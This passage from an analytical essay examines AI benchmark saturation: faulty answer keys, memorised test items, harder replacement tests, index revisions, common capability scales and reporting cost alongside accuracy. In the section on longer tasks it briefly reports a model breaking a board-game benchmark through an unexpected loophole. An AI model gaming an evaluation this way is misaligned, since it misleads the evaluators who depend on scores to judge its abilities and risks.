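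A model that got every faulty MMLU question marked wrong could score at most about 93.5%. If it matched the answer key on a quarter of those questions, as random guessing among four options would, it could score about 95%. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because most readers may still choose the answer in the key when a question is unclear.

A model scoring 97% would have to match the answer key on more than half of the faulty questions, even if it made no other mistakes. It might have memorised the key from its training data or learned the habits of question writers, or the experts might have counted harmless flaws as errors. Gema and colleagues found that in two subjects, formal logic and professional law, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and they suggest memorisation as a possible reason. The evidence for memorisation is weaker in law,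 because a common flaw there is not specifying US law, and a model that assumes US law would match the key without having seen it.

Faulty answer keys can make scores on a saturated test look stuck at a low level. In virology, where 57 of the 100 sampled questions had errors, ten leading models had scored between 55% and 60% on the original test. They scored between 86% and 93% on the 43 questions without errors, so the low plateau came mostly from the answer key.

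Removing the faulty questions did little to show which model was best at virology. Gema and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first. But the original ranking included more models. In the new ranking of ten, Llama tied for first with three others, and the best and worst models were only three questions apart.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. A model that answers 97% of MMLU's sound questions correctly gets about 2.8% of the full test wrong, but errors in the key could cause up to another 6.5% to be marked wrong. At that maximum, 70% of its apparent mistakes would be unrelated to its ability. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes the same problem in a task of identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, where leading models now get more than 90% of items right.

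Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from fifteen benchmarks that researchers regarded as saturated and measured how many model failures were real rather than caused by faulty questions. They examined every question that at least one leading model had failed, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The average number of errors per model then fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. It fell from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, a set of harder school mathematics problems, so about half of the failures there were real. On MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, faulty questions caused only 5% of the errors.

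Correcting a test's answer key makes the remaining errors easier to interpret, but it does not make the test harder. Models averaged 4.3 errors on the 273 questions left in the SVAMP sample, an accuracy of about 98%, and at that level each question gives little information. Vendrow and colleagues wanted the corrected tests for another purpose, to find simple tasks on which models are still not fully reliable. For example, they found that three models, when asked which of two events happened second, usually named the first.

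Heineman and colleagues looked for a link between faulty questions and a poor ability to separate models. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so the link is weak.

### SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older set. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 passed. Even so, many of the tasks that models later failed turned out to be faulty.

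OpenAI's later audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, requiring details the instructions did not mention. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests that were too broad, checking for work the instructions did not ask for. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

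The auditors found that 82 of the 138 tasks they checked were faulty. They had chosen tasks that were difficult for models, so the share of faulty tasks is probably lower among the 362 they did not check.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

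OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2 and two models from other developers, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, by having GPT-5 question them about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce solutions or the exact wording of instructions for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given hints, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

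In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The benchmark's faulty tests and the models' memorised solutions together made a stronger case for this than either alone. A benchmark with faulty tests can still rank models if the faults affect them all equally. But if some models have memorised solutions that pass those tests, a higher score may reflect greater exposure to the tasks.

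### Ability, contamination and tuning

A score on a fixed benchmark can rise because models have become more capable, because test items have entered their training data, or because developers have repeatedly tuned their models to the benchmark's format. For instance, a developer might choose training data and settings that help with four-option exam questions without using the test questions.

The evidence for tuning is mostly indirect. Akhtar and colleagues suggest tuning as one reason why older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated, and why private tests, whose items models are less likely to have seen, did not clearly take longer to saturate. They acknowledge that their study does not establish the cause.

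The three causes lead to different results when researchers change the test:

| Check | Greater ability | Test items in training data | Tuning to the format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions in the same format | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains |
| Same skill in a different format | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Gain shrinks |
| Questions with a wrong key | Few matches with the key | Many matches with the key | Few matches with the key |
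| Request to recite test material | Model fails | Model often succeeds | Model fails |

New questions give the clearest evidence of whether a model has memorised answers, provided they are as hard as the old ones. If a model scores 95% on the original test and 88% on a new version, it may have memorised some answers, or the new questions may be harder. Testing an older model, trained before the original questions were published, helps to show which is true. If its score falls by a similar amount, the new questions are probably harder.

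A model's ability to recite a solution does not prove that seeing it in training raised the model's score, because the model might have solved the task anyway. A model may also have benefited from seeing a solution it cannot recite. Scores can rise for both reasons at once, since a model can become more capable while more test items enter its training data.

OpenAI's evidence shows that leading models had seen some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The company also reports that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but does not say how much more likely. In its audit, OpenAI did not compare the models on new tasks of equal difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the recent rise in the best score came from better programming.

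## What evaluators do when scores plateau

Evaluators often respond to a saturated benchmark by writing a harder one. They can also correct faulty items in the old benchmark, drop it from their comparisons, or put its results on a common scale with those of other tests. A harder test can again show differences between the best models, but writing one takes time and expert labour, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

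### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Evaluators have replaced exam-style tests several times. MMLU-Pro, an adaptation of MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four, so random guessing scores 10% instead of 25%. By early 2026, the best models had nearly the same scores on it. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam have harder, more specialised questions.

GPQA lasted longer than most benchmarks. Greg Burnham, head of benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, said on its podcast that GPQA appeared at the end of 2023 and was only really saturated two years later. During that time developers introduced reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before answering, and these quickly saturated several mathematics tests. Burnham attributes GPQA's longevity to the effort that went into making it. Experts reviewed every question and tried questions from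 outside their own fields, so the designers knew, for instance, that physicists found the chemistry questions hard.

Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined version called HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. By Wang's rule for paired comparisons, the standard error of the gap between the first two is about 1.5 points, so the 4-point lead is significant. The lead comes entirely from the knowledge questions, on which Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, so half of the test already shows no difference between the top two models.

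### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem, and it must return an answer that a program can check.

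When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). That matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems Epoch keeps private. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

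The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original version. Scores might then have levelled off near 60%, and readers could have mistaken the test's limit for a limit of the models.

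Very hard tests also tend to be small. For models scoring around 50% on 41 problems, the standard error is about 8 points, so by Wang's rule a lead must be about 15 points, or seven problems, to be significant. Tier 4 was therefore large enough to show a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but too small to reliably rank models with similar scores within that range.

OpenAI, which makes Astra, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so keeping the problems private protects less against OpenAI than against other developers. But other evidence also points to the jump in mathematical ability. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists several open research problems that AI had solved by August 2026, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI system disproved in May.

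Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark consists of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Nobody knew the solutions when the test appeared, so a model could not have memorised them. Because the list is fixed, failures are visible as well as successes.

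Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the other four models scored 0%. The test leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but it cannot rank those four against each other. Each problem also becomes less reliable as a test once someone publishes a solution, because later models may train on it.

### Giving up part of the old recipe

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argued that classic reasoning benchmarks had become obsolete as a format. These benchmarks use only text, have answers that are easy to grade, take an expert at most several hours, and contain tasks that experts still do better than models. On this view, a new benchmark has to give up at least one of these properties, which makes it slower and more expensive to build.

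Adding images is the smallest change. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA furniture kit, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, although people could probably do the task in well under half an hour. This room for improvement may not last, since Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models had become much better at a related task, spotting mistakes in furniture assembly.

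Epoch also suggests longer tasks, such as a series of card games in which a model has to improve with practice, or a large software project. Earlier tests of this kind gave a model a very long text and required it to keep track of the contents. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one of them, when no earlier model had reached 40%. Long tasks can give a model more chances to find a loophole, and Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found an unexpected way to break Epoch's board game benchmark.

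Evaluators who give up easy grading can use tests that look more like real work, but someone has to judge the results. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as those of human contestants. Epoch cites this as a precedent and proposes using other existing forms of judgment in the same way, for example by submitting AI work to law reviews or short-story contests. Such judgments draw on long experience, but a contest takes place once a year and a benchmark may have to test a new model every week.

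The remaining option is to set tasks beyond human experts. Besides open mathematics problems, Epoch recommends optimisation tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, where a model can keep improving after it passes the best human result. A checker can still grade these automatically, but evaluators don't know the highest possible score. If scores level off, they cannot tell whether the models have stalled or have found nearly the best possible solution.

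### Correcting faulty tests

Correcting a benchmark is usually cheaper than replacing it, and can bring the highest achievable score back to nearly 100%. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but the benchmark still needed more correction than its makers had expected. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%).

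Checking every question by hand is slow, so researchers at the Stanford AI Lab use the pattern of models' answers to decide which questions to check first. For example, a question that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones is probably flawed. A language model then reviews the question before human experts see it. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions that the method ranked as most suspicious turned out to be flawed. That figure does not measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

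In October 2026 Epoch AI began auditing other organisations' benchmarks as well. Its Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes as an effort to provide consistent information about quality, class benchmarks as verified, flawed, or undecided for lack of information. Users can then avoid flawed ones without checking them themselves.

### Revising an index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, which the company replaces as models master them. It dropped MMLU-Pro in January 2026. Then, as new models arrived in quick succession, it revised the list of benchmarks three times in under two months. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had delayed changes to keep the index stable through recent launches, but that the pace of progress now required an interim update.

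| Version | Date in 2026 | Components removed | Components added | Weight on tests with private questions or answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 | September 4 | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | 𝜏³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% |
| 5.0 | October 27 | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | HLE-Diamond, a harder CritPt, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 60% |

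Most of the new components are long practical tasks. AA-Briefcase, for example, simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files. FrontierCode grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it.

Changing the components can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. On September 4, GPT-6 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.1 and 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, after the update to version 4.3, Artificial Analysis (2026) showed Astra tied for first and 6 points ahead of Sol.

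Version 5.0 had a larger effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By Artificial Analysis's count, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader. The old components may have been too easy to show the difference, or the new ones may test skills that open models happen to lack. Developers of open models may also have tuned them to public tests, which now count for less, but this explains the gap less well. Kimi was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public and account for about 7 of the 12 points.

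The harder version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, shows how a revision can widen the gap between models' scores without adding evidence that the models differ. Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models also solve all of the removed questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, a gap of 6 points. In both cases GPT-6 Astra answers between four and five more questions correctly, so a paired test would give the same result. Removing the easy questions saves money and makes the difference easier to see, but it doesn't make the test better at separating the models.

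Several of the new components also have too few questions to show which model is best. Astra leads Opus by 4 points on the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, and it leads the second-best model by 3 points on the hard CritPt questions. Artificial Analysis averages three runs on the first test and five on the second. Even if averaging reduced all of the noise as much as possible, a lead on either test would have to exceed 6 points to be significant.

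Each revision also interrupts the historical record, because older models have no score on the new tests until someone pays to run them. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka keeps a gallery of language models that includes their index scores. On November 2, 2026, he found version 5.0 scores for only 15 of the gallery's 87 models that Artificial Analysis covers. Globaia, which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to an Epoch AI index because only the newest models had been re-scored for version 5.

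### Common scales

Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, keeps old and new benchmarks together instead of replacing one set with another. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles item response theory but treats each benchmark as if it were a single item. Every model m has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how steeply scores rise with capability:

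expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. No model has to take every test, as long as enough models have taken more than one.

Suppose a weak model has a score only on an old test, a strong model has one only on a new test, a third model has scores on both, and both slopes are 1. The weak model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The third model scores 95% on the old test, which puts it 2.9 units above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the new test, which puts it 1.0 unit below. The new test is therefore 3.9 units harder than the old one. If the strong model scores 73% on the new test, it is 1.0 unit above that test's difficulty and 4.9 units above the weak model, even though the two models were never tested on the same questions.

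A test that no longer separates the leading models can still rank weaker ones and help compare them with the rest. Epoch AI uses SuperGLUE, MMLU and HellaSwag for this purpose, alongside recent benchmarks. If guessing can earn points on a test, Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that random guessing gets zero.

The capability values have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Separate benchmarks that saturate one after another could not have shown this trend.

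The link between tests is least reliable near a ceiling. If the third model in the example had scored 97% on the old test instead of 95%, the estimated distance between the weak and strong models would have grown from 4.9 to 5.5 units. A couple of points of noise near the top shift the estimate as much as a change from 50% to 63%. In practice, Epoch averages over many models and tests, which helps when the errors are random but not when all models lose marks on the same faulty questions.

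If every component were near its ceiling, the index would still score every model but would give little information about the best ones. The formula gives a difference of 0.7 units between models scoring 98% and 99%, the same as between models scoring 50% and 67%. On a 1,000-item test, the first pair differ by ten answers and the second by 170, so a handful of wrong answer keys could reverse the order of the first pair. The index has no upper limit, but to distinguish the leading models it needs at least some tests that they still fail.

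A single scale also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, a lead equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. When Epoch used only software engineering tests, Fable led 167 to 164. A buyer who chose between them for programming by overall score would pick the wrong one.

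The underlying data are also uneven. Epoch runs some tests itself but takes other scores from public leaderboards or developers' announcements, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that estimates can vary with how a model is run. Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results and recalculates the index.

Artificial Analysis took a similar approach when it released version 5.0. Its separate Artificial Analysis Progress Index uses item response theory to compare models released years apart, so the main index can change as frontier models improve.

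### What a new test costs

Measuring human performance on a benchmark costs more when the tasks are longer. Suppose evaluators want two people to complete each of 50 new tasks, and each task takes a skilled person 32 hours. These human baselines would require 3,200 hours of work, not counting failed attempts or time spent writing the tasks. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, they would cost $960,000. The same baselines for 50 half-hour tasks would require 50 hours and cost $15,000.

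Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue formally that the cost of new benchmark items will keep rising. In their model, as in item response theory, a useful item has a difficulty close to the best models' capability, c. A new item therefore costs about C(c), where C is the price of producing an item of a given difficulty. They assume that C increases at a growing rate because few experts can write the hardest questions, so each further gain in capability makes replacement items more expensive than the last gain did.

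The conclusion depends on that assumption, and Esposito and Zhang offer pay data as evidence for it. The data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a company that supplies expert labour to AI developers and benefits from the view that such labour is scarce. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

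Those figures support the claim that harder work costs more per hour, but they are weak evidence that the cost rises at a growing rate. They compare only the top and bottom quarters, so they cannot show how cost changes between those groups or beyond the hardest tasks in the data. Much of the work on the platform was also not benchmark writing.

Some benchmarks don't need experts to invent each item. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to reproduce an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and can run the original program, which also supplies the correct outputs. The designers can raise the difficulty by choosing a larger program, from a few dozen lines of code to millions. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main developer, estimates that AI tools roughly doubled the speed of the work.

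Even so, models solved many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release. They solved one whose original has about 16,000 lines of code, which Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Lower costs per task do not help much if models advance faster than a team can build new ones. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for it than anyone has for creating meaningful tests at the frontier.

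### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Safety evaluators often use benchmarks to establish what a model cannot do. If a model fails at simple laboratory planning, for instance, it probably cannot plan the production of a biological weapon. Once a model passes, evaluators can no longer draw this reassurance from the test, but they have not shown that the model is dangerous, since the real task may be much harder than the test.

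METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that the model completes half of the time. In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval that extended to 60 hours. The upper limit was uncertain because the model succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks, which left too few difficult ones for METR to determine the limit of its ability.

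Anthropic had the same problem with Opus 4.6, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not. They knew the work well, but outsiders have less reason to trust a developer's survey of its staff than a test they can repeat. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task are more direct, but they can take months, and developers may have released a stronger model by then.

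To show that a model is not capable enough to pose a particular danger, evaluators need relevant tasks that the model still fails. Correcting an answer key or putting scores on a common scale does not remove that need. An index can show that one model is more capable than another, but not that either is too weak to pose the danger.

Adamczewski replies to such worries that good tests will become more valuable as they become more expensive. Knowing what models can do matters more as they grow more powerful, and if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test could charge a large premium. Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks against AI companies' revenue. Stewart gives annualised revenues of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, so a $1 million benchmark would cost about 0.001% of their combined revenue.

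Burnham recommends saving time by releasing a few hard tasks first and abandoning the project if models solve them. Burnham also argues that a benchmark is useful even if models saturate it on release, because it replaces a vague impression of their ability with a measurement. That is true for tracking progress, but a saturated test cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

Developers may not fund the tests that the public needs most. Esposito and Zhang point out that whoever pays for a benchmark receives only part of its benefit, so private spending will be too low even when the total benefit exceeds the cost. A developer has a clear commercial reason to pay for a comparison with its rivals, but less reason to fund an independent test whose result might delay its release.

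## The argument for reporting cost

The argument for reporting cost alongside accuracy has four premises: developers can raise accuracy by using more resources, users bear costs that rankings leave out, developers build the kinds of models that rank highly, and cost can still separate models whose accuracy is equal. Two papers founded the argument: *Green AI*, by Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's critique of leaderboards (2020). Both rely on the first three premises, which would also apply to a benchmark on which no model scores above 50%. Only the fourth premise connects cost with saturation.

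### Buying accuracy

By the time Schwartz and colleagues wrote *Green AI*, the compute used to train leading models had grown an estimated 300,000-fold in six years. They gave the name Red AI to research that pursues record accuracy through massive computation, in effect "buying" better results. They wanted more Green AI, meaning research that produces new results without raising the computational cost. A short formula gives the cost of a result, R:

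Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

E is the cost of processing one example, such as a sentence or a photograph. D is the number of training examples. H is the number of experiments developers run to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training. The total cost is proportional to each factor, so doubling all three multiplies it by eight.

Schwartz and colleagues give examples of each. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the larger version of BERT, so processing each input took more computation. BERT learned from 3 billion word pieces, and a later model, XLNet, learned from 32 billion. In one search for a better design, Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks, but a leaderboard would list only the best one.

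The formula is a simplification, as the paper that introduced it acknowledges. It ignores that some settings require more computation per example than others, and that training often passes over the same data several times. It also has no term for how often people use the finished model.

Each extra unit of spending improves accuracy less than the one before. In one study of object recognition, accuracy rose linearly as the number of training images grew exponentially. If every doubling of the data adds 2 points, a gain of 10 points takes five doublings, or 32 times as much data. Larger models show the same pattern. ResNeXt used almost 35% more computation per image than an earlier model, ResNet, and was only half a point more accurate.

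Developers now also raise accuracy by using more compute at inference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the limit for agents from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. Returns diminish here too. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on its first attempt. Increasing its retries from 1,000 to a million only about doubled its success rate, from over 15% to over 30%.

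Extra spending does not always improve a model's results. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. A more expensive model is not always more accurate, either. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares eight models on programming tasks, and the most expensive, Kimi-K2, was also the least accurate. Because cost does not always rise with accuracy, readers cannot reliably infer one from the other, which makes it more important to publish both.

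Critics can reply that some discoveries are worth almost any price because they become cheap later. The best early version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, needed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors for a single game, at over $1,000 an hour. Later versions were far more efficient. A field that penalised expense might have discouraged the early version and never reached the later ones. Expensive runs are also useful to safety evaluators, who want to know what a model can do before falling prices make that ability widely available.

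This is a good reason not to subtract cost from a score or exclude expensive entries, but it isn't a reason to withhold the cost. Schwartz and colleagues call Green AI "a valuable option not an exclusive mandate" and accept that Red AI has made important contributions. A published cost would even have helped the developers of AlphaGo's successors by giving them a figure to improve on.

### Costs that rankings ignore

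Developers can shift part of the cost of a score onto users by training a model with less compute and making up for it with more inference, which users pay for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

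Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the conflict in terms of utility, which in economics means the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer of models, an approach they admit is unorthodox, so that they can compare its utility with that of a practitioner who uses the models. The leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, so as a model's accuracy improves, utility increases only when the model overtakes a rival. A practitioner's utility rises smoothly with accuracy and falls as the model's size, delay and energy use increase.

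In one example, a simple word-counting model scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the best model 92%. A new model scoring 85% would rank second. Raising its score to 91% would not change its rank, although a practitioner would benefit from every extra point. Making it ten times cheaper would not change its rank either.

No single ranking suits everyone, because the best choice of model depends on how much a right answer is worth. Suppose the 92% model costs 5 cents per answer, the 85% model costs 1 cent, and wrong answers do no harm. If a right answer is worth 10 cents, the 85% model yields an average profit of 7.5 cents per question and the 92% model yields 4.2 cents. If a right answer is worth $1, the 92% model yields 87 cents and the 85% model yields 84 cents. The two are equally profitable when a right answer is worth about 57 cents.

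Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require developers to report figures such as model size, training time, latency and energy efficiency. Users could then weight these figures to produce their own rankings. They want reporting to be compulsory because developers have little incentive to do it voluntarily.

The smooth curve is a simplification. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of jobs, and one that does so 99% of the time finishes 82%. Someone with such a job may pay several times as much for those 4 percentage points, so near the top of a benchmark, a difference in accuracy too small to measure may matter more to a user than a large difference in price.

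Prices also change quickly, so a published cost could soon mislead. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Almost all of that fall comes from new models rather than price cuts on existing ones. In any given month, fewer than 5% of models with private weights changed their listed price.

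The cost figure for a particular model version therefore usually stays correct, while the version's standing against newer rivals changes. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version's share of the marketplace's revenue halves within twelve weeks, mostly because rivals release newer versions. Accuracy figures age in the same way and are still worth publishing. Evaluators can help by dating each cost and giving the number of tokens behind it, so that readers can recalculate it at current prices.

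### Do developers build what rankings reward?

Schwartz and colleagues classified 60 papers from three leading AI conferences by the main contribution each presented. Between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed at better accuracy. At the two conferences that focus on experiments, only 10% and 20% argued for a new efficiency result. Researchers evidently prioritized what leaderboards measure, but the survey could not show that leaderboards caused this.

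Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model the incentive as a game. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as mathematics and coding, and tries to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. The game counts a developer's own spending against it but leaves out the price users pay for an answer, so a developer gains nothing in the game by making its model cheaper to run. In data from OpenRouter and LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their rivals. This may be because they respond to rankings or, more simply, because progress is easier for whoever is behind.

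However, customers can reward cheap models even if leaderboards don't. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that researchers were building them anyway. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and kept 97% of its language ability. The market has since moved further toward cheap models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that in August 2026 open-weight models, which are usually cheaper, handled 56% of the tokens passing through a service run by the web company Vercel.

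Buyers seemed less sensitive to price in 2025. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results, yet accounted for less than 30% of the tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025) also found that closed models dominated, even though they cost six times as much on average. According to MIT Sloan, they estimated that moving customers to the best-value models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide. This is a large extrapolation, since the marketplace they studied has less than 1% of the total trade.

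Publishing costs would help if buyers overlooked cheap models because they lacked information, but they may have had good reasons to pay more. Demirer and colleagues suspect that closed models have advantages that benchmarks do not measure, and a cost column would not reveal those. The later figures from Vercel come from a different service, so they do not show how far OpenRouter's customers have changed their minds.

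A better answer to the market objection is that buyers can look up the price of a token but not the number of tokens their task will need. On a synthetic reasoning test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75%, but Gemini used an average of 14,416 tokens per question, compared with 6,232 for o4-mini.

Differences in cost between models can be large enough to reverse a buyer's choice. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1% at $87.70 per attempt, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 39.0% at $38.65. Buyers can identify the better value only if someone has measured both cost and accuracy.

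### Separating models with equal accuracy

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how cost can distinguish agents with the same accuracy. They studied CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, one agent solved every task and several others solved all but one, scoring 97.4%. Among those that scored 97.4%, an agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less than one running on GPT-5.4. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can remain useful after its accuracy scores have saturated.

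Such comparisons do not require a saturated test. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2% at $234.63 per attempt, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 41.2% at $52.12. A buyer may well accept a score 3 percentage points lower for less than a quarter of the price.

A sceptic could still object that cost adds no information about what a model can do, because a company can halve its prices without changing its model. On OWE-Bench, Astra used fewer tokens than Sol but cost four and a half times as much because each token was more expensive. Differences in token use are more informative when models are the same size, because they then reflect how much work each model needs to reach an answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a comparison of small reasoning models in which some took up to 3.3 times as many tokens, and five times as long, to achieve similar accuracy.

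AISI argues that a model's capability is a curve, because performance depends on how much compute the model may use. On security tasks, AISI estimated one recent model's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, as about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. A score is therefore incomplete without the compute limit under which it was achieved. If two models reach the same score and one used far less compute, that model might score higher if allowed as much compute as the other.

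That reply works well for a hard benchmark, where evaluators can raise the budget and see whether the score improves, but it is much weaker for a saturated one. A model already at the ceiling cannot score higher with more compute, so evaluators cannot tell whether its ability would have kept rising.

### A tie at 96%

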